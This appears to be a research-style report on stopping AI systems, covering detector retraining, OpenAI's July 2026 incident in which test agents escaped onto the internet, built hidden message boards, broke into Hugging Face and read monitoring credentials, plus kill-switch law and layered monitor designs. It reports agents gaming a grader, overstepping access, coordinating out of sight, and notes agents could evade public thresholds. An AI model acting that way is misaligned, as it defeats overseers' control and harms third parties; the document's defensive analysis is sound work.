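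A new version of a detector may stop different sessions than the old one without changing the number of alarms. Two versions could each flag 1,000 sessions a day but agree on only 700. The new version would then allow 300 sessions that the old one would have stopped, and stop 300 that the old one would have allowed. A developer can find these differences by running both versions on the same saved sessions, as long as those sessions include the kinds of case that matter.

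Developers can't avoid the problem by never retraining. An activation classifier usually needs new training for each new model because activations have different meanings in different models. A chain-of-thought monitor may also behave differently when the company edits the monitor's instructions or replaces its underlying model. Even if the detector stays the same, the models it monitors change, so a catch rate measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists possible sudden shifts in models' abilities and tendencies with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

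These updates also affect how halts end. Some of the training environments Anthropic had shut were on hold until an updated classifier was ready, a test that did not exist when work there stopped.

### Explaining a halt

An exchange can explain a market halt by saying that the index fell 7% below the previous day's close. A stop triggered by an activation classifier is harder to explain. Its developers can show that the score of 0.90 came from adding 3.0 for the first activation, −0.2 for the second and 2.4 for the third, then subtracting the constant of 3 and converting the result to a score. But the first activation has no agreed meaning in ordinary language, and a real classifier uses thousands of activations. A researcher whose work was stopped therefore can't dispute the reason, and a regulator can't judge whether it was a good one.

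Chain-of-thought monitors can give their reasons in words, and self-assessment includes a one-sentence explanation with each result. These explanations help reviewers decide what to look at first. But they are more text from the same kind of model, and may not describe what produced the score. Reviewers can test an explanation by removing the passage it cites and running the monitor again; if the score barely changes, something else caused the alarm.

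Lindsey describes a growing need to find out why models misbehave and explain it to the public, and Anthropic's team has used its tools to investigate several incidents. But these investigations take time, and they explain the model's behaviour rather than why a detector fired.

The best explanation for a halt is usually evidence that people can check without trusting the detector. If an automated investigator cites a command that opened a connection to an outside server, staff can check the network log for that connection. An alarm based only on activations may come before the model has written or done anything wrong. That is the best time to stop the model, but staff then have no log entry to check.

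## Who must act on an alarm, and how fast

Even when staff can check an alarm, someone still has to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the agents' work continued or soon resumed.

### From the first warning to the halt

The technical report that OpenAI published on the incident gives enough dates and times to follow these decisions.

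| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access | Nothing that ended the activity |
| June 27 | A security alert led to agents taking a hacking test | The test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | Take the service offline and repair it |
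| July 7 | The service was running again, with the known weaknesses blocked | Resume the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face | No decision to make |
| July 19 | A security alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | Stop the tests, about five and a half hours later |

The alert on June 27 worked. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't say why, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so tracing the activity to the test may have made the alert seem harmless.

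Information also got lost between teams. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about it or know what the agents' messages to each other meant. Staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. Early on July 8, agents got back onto the internet by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

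OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

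The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind, so the danger had not ended with the earlier runs.

Even then, the halt took days. Responders had to disable 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running.

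### OpenAI's default halt

By August 26, OpenAI had introduced a procedure with time limits:

1. When a chain-of-thought monitor finds concerning activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI describes this as a goal.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those paged have the option to end the experiment at once.
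3. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step is a default halt, a rule that activity stops after an alarm unless someone shows in time that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered a page quickly. According to its summary of the incident, OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

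A default halt changes what happens in doubtful cases. Suppose a company has 20 severe alarms a month, two of them real. Within half an hour, staff can prove that 14 of the 18 false alarms are harmless, but they can't settle the other four or the two real ones. Under a default halt, they pause work six times, four of them needlessly. If they needed proof of danger before pausing, they would let work continue in all six cases.

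People who are allowed to stop something don't always do it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a railway station near Boston in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. He died ten days later. OpenAI's procedure assigns the job to particular people and sets a deadline, which makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else will act.

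It is less clear that the procedure would have stopped the test on June 27. The alert that day came from a security tool, not a chain-of-thought monitor, and OpenAI might not have classed it among the most severe. The responders might also have called it a false alarm because they had found an innocent-sounding cause. It was a true alarm, since the agents were using a channel they weren't supposed to have. The procedure's success will depend heavily on whether staff treat knowing which test an alert came from as proof that nothing is wrong. In August, OpenAI was still developing the framework that would define the response each behaviour requires.

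If both steps take their full 30 minutes, an hour passes between detection and a pause. On July 19, the pause would have come at about 13:03, well before agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43. But on July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board only 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from its systems. An alarm that came only when the break-in began would have left people too little time to follow the procedure. This is the main argument for automatic shutdown, although an automatic shutdown also removes the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

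### What a test with hindsight can show

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff could have used the new procedure with many hours to spare.

The claim is plausible. Agents set up the new message board about two and a half days before the breach, so there was plenty of activity to detect. Their written reasoning was also unusually frank. OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit about trying to deceive the automated grader, with little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

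But OpenAI also says that, while investigating the incident, it used what it learned to improve its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, the monitor was tested on an incident that had helped to improve it. The test can then show that the monitor would catch a close repeat, but it is much weaker evidence about an incident that unfolds differently.

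The size of the attack made detection easier as well. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a monitor has only a 5% chance of flagging any one of these agents, and that its chances are independent. The probability that it flags at least one of 50 is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The same monitor would miss an agent working alone 95% of the time. The chances of detecting each agent would not be independent, because the agents wrote about the same things and a monitor that missed one might miss the others. Still, a monitor's success against a crowd is weak evidence of how well it would detect a single agent.

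OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the test either. A monitor that paged staff about every agent in a hacking test would have caught this incident, but staff would soon have learned to ignore its alerts. OpenAI also found that the safety filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. That finding has the same problem, because the filters look for dangerous hacking and would probably have flagged honest attempts at the test too. OpenAI had switched them off to measure what the models could do.

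Somewhat better evidence comes from "auto-review", a feature of OpenAI's coding product. It uses a second model to check actions that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested. Auto-review was designed for ordinary customers, so its success is less likely to depend on advance knowledge of this incident.

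Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the claim about the monitor. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI could run a fairer test by running a version of the monitor from before July 8 on all of that month's hacking tests, including those in which nothing went wrong. Since the failure on June 27 was in the decision, OpenAI could also test how staff decide by showing them the resulting alarms without telling them which were real.

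### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out whether such failures are common, Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method, then had two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

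In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The other 241 were stopped in several ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

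The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five dangerous AI systems escape control. Some harms were over before anybody could react, as when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, killing its driver. Perez doesn't count a company withdrawing its product afterwards as a stop. Stops that prevent harm are also less likely to be reported, so the database probably contains too few of them.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, much as OpenAI's staff could have on June 27. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority was missing. This split is less reliable than the headline figure. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on whether a stop had occurred, but in only about 60% on whether one had been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he fixed in advance.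 When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents, and technology in 126. The split depends partly on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar material as a legal problem, even though nobody can reliably screen for them in advance. Among the 35 incidents involving AI agents, technology was missing in 30, but 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The incidents also end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they offer little guidance on how to stop a large group of software agents. They do show that harmful systems often keep running even when someone has the power to stop them.

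### What the law requires

OpenAI set its default halt itself and can change it. Few laws would require another company to have anything similar. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. He counted any power for a public authority to order a halt, any duty on a company to carry one out, and any requirement to build in the ability to stop. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the share with binding stop requirements from 18% to only 25%.

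Only three of the seven provide a way to stop an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident, and that action can include suspending the system. It also lets government agencies require a suspension.

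The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The organisation often depends on the supplier for the information it needs to recognise a risk. No public authority has the power to use the stop button.

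The Act also lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. That could take a dangerous model off the market, but it would be a slow response to agents already carrying out an attack. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days.

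US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill, which has not become law, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

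The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have five days to decide on the request, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company knew the outcome, although it could also go to court. Suspending orders during an appeal would avoid that problem, but a dangerous system could then keep running until the appeal was decided.

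According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the Secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill itself requires the Secretary to first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. An AI system that hides its actions from a monitor or interferes with a shutdown order would qualify, even if it caused no damage. A dangerous ability alone would not be enough.

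The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known case of AI agents escaping their developer's control, began in a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment, and OpenAI could argue that it still applied. The bill also defines the companies it covers by the technology they offer to others, so it is unclear whether it applies to a model kept for internal research. For both reasons, the bill as drafted might not clearly cover the attack.

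### Who may restart a halted system

A US stock market halt at the 7% level ends after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has found out why prices fell. A timer makes less sense for AI agents, because the underlying problem will still be there when the time runs out.

OpenAI's restart on July 7 shows why the conditions for resuming matter. Staff had blocked the weaknesses that the agents had used, but had not dealt with the agents' habit of looking for a way out when a task seemed impossible. The agents found another route within about a day.

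After the July 19 halt, OpenAI let work resume only if it met requirements for isolation, network access, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk hacking tests did not restart automatically. The company says its revised response plan will specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its August report doesn't name them.

Perez found that none of the forty documents specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they would need. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model and its activity records, which would help investigators find the cause, but it has no rule on restarting and no test for when the danger has passed. When the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, it published no condition for lifting the order.

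Perez proposes that each emergency order state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who can certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. Expiry would protect companies from an order that officials had forgotten or could no longer justify. But it could let a dangerous system restart before an investigation was finished, so the government would need enough staff and access to show in time that the order was still necessary.

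He also discusses a proposal to make AI chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation, so a system would need permission to continue as well as to restart. Delays or mistakes by the authority would then be much more disruptive, and someone would still have to decide what evidence was good enough for renewal.

Whoever approves a restart probably needs to know more than the person who ordered the halt. One worrying alert can justify stopping a test for an hour, but a restart exposes other people to the danger again if the diagnosis is wrong. The approver should at least see every earlier alarm about the same system. On July 7, that would have included the observations from late May and the June 27 alert, which showed that the trouble went beyond the software OpenAI had just repaired.

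## Designs that combine fixed rules with learned detectors

The security alert on June 27 worked, but no rule required OpenAI's staff to stop the test. A company could address this by requiring a fixed response to a detector's alarm. It could also let either a rule or a detector halt the system, or require both to agree. Other designs let a detector adjust a published limit, or start with a small halt and expand it if the alarms continue.

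### When either trigger may halt

Suppose a fixed rule catches 40% of dangerous sessions, a learned detector catches 50%, and either can halt a session. If their misses are independent, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of dangerous sessions get through. But if the rule catches only sessions that the detector also catches, 50% get through, the same as with the detector alone.

The table adds the other arrangements. All the figures are illustrative. "Complete overlap" means the detector also flags everything the rule flags, rightly or wrongly.

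| Arrangement | Dangerous sessions missed | Harmless sessions halted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60% | 1% |
| Detector alone | 50% | 2% |
| Either may halt, independent errors | 30% | 2.98% |
| Either may halt, complete overlap | 50% | 2% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 80% | 0.02% |
| Both must agree, complete overlap | 60% | 1% |

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants make the same choice when they install two sensors. According to Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), letting either sensor shut the plant down cuts the chance that the shutdown fails when needed from 3.3% to 0.14%, but doubles needless shutdowns. An improvement that large depends on the sensors failing independently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a design defect can go undetected in testing and then disable several redundant safety systems together,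 or set them off when nothing is wrong.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether checks on AI agents fail together, using 560 examples of actions that a safety check should block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, which is close to the actual 1.3%. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%.

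Adding crude rules to a panel can therefore catch more missed actions than adding another sophisticated judge. Yang added the patterns to each of the four possible panels of three judges. Across the four panels, the patterns caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. If referring an action to a person also counts as catching it, the patterns caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21. An extra set of patterns for cloud computing cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but didn't help the panels, because every panel had already caught the additional cases.

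These results probably overstate how well the rules work. The developers had tuned the rules on some of the examples, and the rules missed 53% of the cases in a set they weren't designed for. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the checks. Yang found no link in the data between the rules' errors and the judges', but doesn't conclude that the errors are independent.

The evidence against relying on several similar judges is stronger. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often favour a safety method that fails in different cases from the others, even if it fails more often.

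If an agent knows the rule and avoids triggering it, the rule catches nothing. The company then catches only the detector's 50%, the same as with no rule, but still has the rule's extra false alarms. Only halts triggered by the rule are easy for outsiders to check.

### When both must agree

Requiring both the rule and the detector to trigger makes sense when halts are very disruptive. In a million harmless sessions, the rule in the example would cause 10,000 needless halts and the detector 20,000, but if their errors were independent, both would trigger in only 200. However, the combination would miss 80% of dangerous sessions. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* describes the same tradeoff in industrial plants, where requiring two signals reduces nuisance shutdowns but doubles the chance of a dangerous failure to shut down.

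Requiring both the rule and the detector to fire also makes evasion easier, because an agent has to avoid only one of them. If the rule is public, an agent can stay just below its threshold and keep running even when the detector fires.

A stock exchange could combine a fixed rule with a learned detector by halting trading only when the market has fallen 7% and the detector finds that trading has become disorderly. This would follow Chen's advice to look for direct evidence of disorder. In Vereckey's account, Chen points out that a needless halt shuts out investors with legitimate reasons to trade.

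Traders near the 7% line would then have less reason to rush, since a fall alone wouldn't stop them from trading. But frightened selling can itself make trading disorderly, so the magnet effect might not disappear. The detector would also have few real crises to learn from. Chen acknowledges that specifying the best rule will take much more work.

A rule that required both a capability threshold and a behavioural trigger would have failed to halt GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, however clear the alarm about its behaviour, because the model was rated below OpenAI's Critical level.

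### A learned alarm with a fixed response

A detector can flag a problem, and a written rule can then determine the response. OpenAI's default halt works this way, except that staff can prevent it by proving in time that the alarm is false.

When a detector's alarm triggers a fixed response, staff can't fail to act on it, although the design still can't catch anything the detector misses. If a detector catches 50% of dangerous sessions and staff act on 60% of its real alarms, only 30% of dangerous sessions end in a halt. Halting automatically on every alarm raises that to 50%. False alarms also trigger the halt, so it has to cause little enough disruption to be justified on weak evidence.

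*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sketches a version for AI agents, including robots. In its example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. The system makes an uncertain estimate of the building's state from its sensors, and a fixed check then gives a yes-or-no verdict. The check blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and allows the robot down a dim corridor if it stays below a set speed. The verdict is kept fixed partly to preserve a record that people can audit. The paper argues for the design but doesn't test it.

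An auditor could compare the log of alarms with the log of halts and find any alarm that the company ignored. But the auditor couldn't tell from the logs whether the detector should have raised more alarms. A company that wanted fewer halts could raise the detector's cut-off or retrain it to raise fewer alarms, without changing its published response. A stricter rule could cover those changes by requiring each new version of the detector to catch at least as many of a fixed set of saved attacks as the old one. An outside auditor would hold the set so that the company couldn't train on it.

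Staff are the most likely to anticipate the halt. A researcher who knows that they will lose half a day's work to an alarm has a reason to seek an exemption from monitoring for a risky experiment.

### A published rule with an adjustable level

A detector can also move a rule's threshold within published limits. Suppose an exchange sets its circuit breaker each morning at five times a learned forecast of the standard deviation of that day's price move, but never below 7% or above 15%. A forecast of 1% would put the threshold at 7%, a forecast of 2% at 10%, and a forecast of 4% at 15%.

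In the first week of March 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 3.3% a day. A threshold based on a forecast from that week would have been 15%, so none of the month's four halts would have happened unless the falls had been much worse without them. That adjustment would leave investors with less protection just as the market became more dangerous. A forecast trained on recent prices would also include any extra volatility that fear of a halt had caused. Chen's advice to allow for volatility avoids some of this, because he means the market's underlying volatility, not its latest moves.

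An exchange loosens its limit in turbulent times so that ordinary price moves don't trigger it, but the threshold for an AI agent should usually tighten when the agent behaves strangely, giving it less freedom. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" that sets how independently an agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. The envelope tightens as conditions get worse.

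Suppose a company's published rule requires a person to review an agent's work after every 20 to 200 actions, and a detector sets the exact number. If something goes wrong at a random point, the next review comes on average about 100 actions later at the loosest setting and 10 at the tightest. A false alarm leads to extra reviews instead of a halt. Even if the detector fails completely, no agent goes more than 200 actions without a review, and an outsider can check that from the records.

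Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, for instance by spacing out bursts of transactions. They recommend changing the conditions for intervention and hiding them from the agents, much as a financial auditor doesn't announce what will prompt a closer look. A company could publish the range of possible thresholds but hide the current one. An agent could still avoid a halt by staying below the lowest threshold in the range, which would be a good result if that threshold is strict enough. As on Xetra, however, agents get many chances to work out a hidden threshold if it often triggers halts.

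### Small halts that widen

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated circuit breakers for economies of AI agents. Automated monitoring checks for anomalies such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The system might first respond by raising the cost of transactions or limiting how often particular agents can act. If that isn't enough, it can pause all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after someone has identified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

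Stopping all agents only when a detector pauses many of them within a short period limits the damage from false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and its detector needlessly pauses an average of ten per hour. A fixed rule stops all of them if the detector pauses 30 or more in the same hour. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of a needless general halt in any hour is less than one in a million.

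Suppose 60 agents join an attack and the detector flags half of them. With the usual false alarms, it pauses about 39 agents, which triggers a general halt. If only ten agents join, it pauses about 15 in all, and five of the attackers continue. The design is good at stopping large groups, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but no better than the detector alone against a few agents. It can also fail because of errors that affect many agents at once. If a software update raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%, false alarms on about 40 harmless agents would trigger a general halt.

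An economy of agents could have a magnet effect. Agents that expect a pause may hurry to finish their transactions, and a rapid rise in transactions is one of the signals that triggers the pause. Tomašev and colleagues predict that agents will hold back, which fits a large agent whose own trades could trigger the pause. Thousands of small agents are more likely to rush, like the small investors in Chen and colleagues' model. Brief early halts would give small agents less reason to rush, unless the next halt is much harsher and its threshold is close to the first, as in China in 2016.

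In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models responded to a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. When 400 agents behaved this way in a simulated stock market, the market crashed in every run. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs with the headline. The crashes disappeared when the researchers added either an automatic order freeze that didn't wait for a language model or hard loss limits outside the model. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs they reviewed describes such a freeze. The simulation can't show how often real agents would behave alike, but it shows that a fixed rule can miss a crash when it tracks the wrong thing and that simple limits close to each agent can prevent one.

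*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic breakers mainly for accidents, in which AI systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too closely for people to keep up. Breaking the connection stops the problem, and people can then investigate and reset the system. An AI system that deliberately resists control would adapt to each measure, so for that case the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

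Gruetzemacher divides his measures into three classes. The mildest disrupt at most one data centre. More serious incidents could justify shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network. The most extreme measures include cutting off power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for these extreme measures because a false alarm would be catastrophic, though he allows exceptions for breakers with extreme thresholds.

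It is hard to tell an accident from resistance while it is happening. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two overlap and that closely connected systems can look hostile even when none of them intends to be. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have been trying to satisfy a grader. It would be safer to make the first small halt automatic in either case, then use the diagnosis to decide how far to widen it and when to restart. Officials who authorise the larger steps would also be answerable for them, which is harder to arrange when a detector triggers them.

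Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system. This only works if disconnection is safe.

### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

Aviation engineers have worked on that problem for decades. One approach is run time assurance, in which a simple, carefully checked monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to do something unsafe. The controller can be a person or a neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) introduce the idea in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* with a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and at about the third call an automatic system leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than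 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777. The main controller gets the best performance from the aircraft, while a second one, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, keeps the plane within the older design's limits. The general form is called the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still return the system to safety.

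A car driving towards a wall shows how the monitor knows when to switch. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is how quickly it can brake. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 56 metres. A car 40 metres from the wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The monitor therefore has to brake before the 56-metre point, however clever the driver is. This is a fixed rule that acts on a prediction, like the one that paused futures trading during the Flash Crash.

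The F-16 system's designers worried about false alarms as much as misses. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, to avoid interfering and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore had it wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. They also let pilots choose between two levels of protection or turn the system off, and had it record every activation.

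The system can wait that long only because it can calculate the last safe moment. That calculation requires a precise definition of an unsafe state, a good model of how the system moves, and a fallback that engineers have checked. AI agents usually lack all three. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail, and that agents work in environments too poorly understood for some of the standard methods. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language models as an open question.

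Stopping an agent isn't always a safe fallback either. If it is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, stopping it could leave staff with no usable copy. Stopping an agent also can't take back a sent email or a stolen password. The monitor must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike the monitoring tool whose credentials OpenAI's agents read in July.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests combining thresholds calibrated through testing with monitors and constraints that engineers have verified. The paper is a research agenda for machines that act in the physical world, where engineers can at least describe many of the dangers.

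For software agents, the approach looks most practical inside a closed test environment. A company could define any connection to an outside server as unsafe, have a separate program check each attempt before it goes through, and freeze the whole environment and save its contents if an agent tries to make one. The check wouldn't depend on why the agent tried to connect. It would still miss harm done through channels the company had allowed, so the company would need a learned detector to monitor what passed through them.
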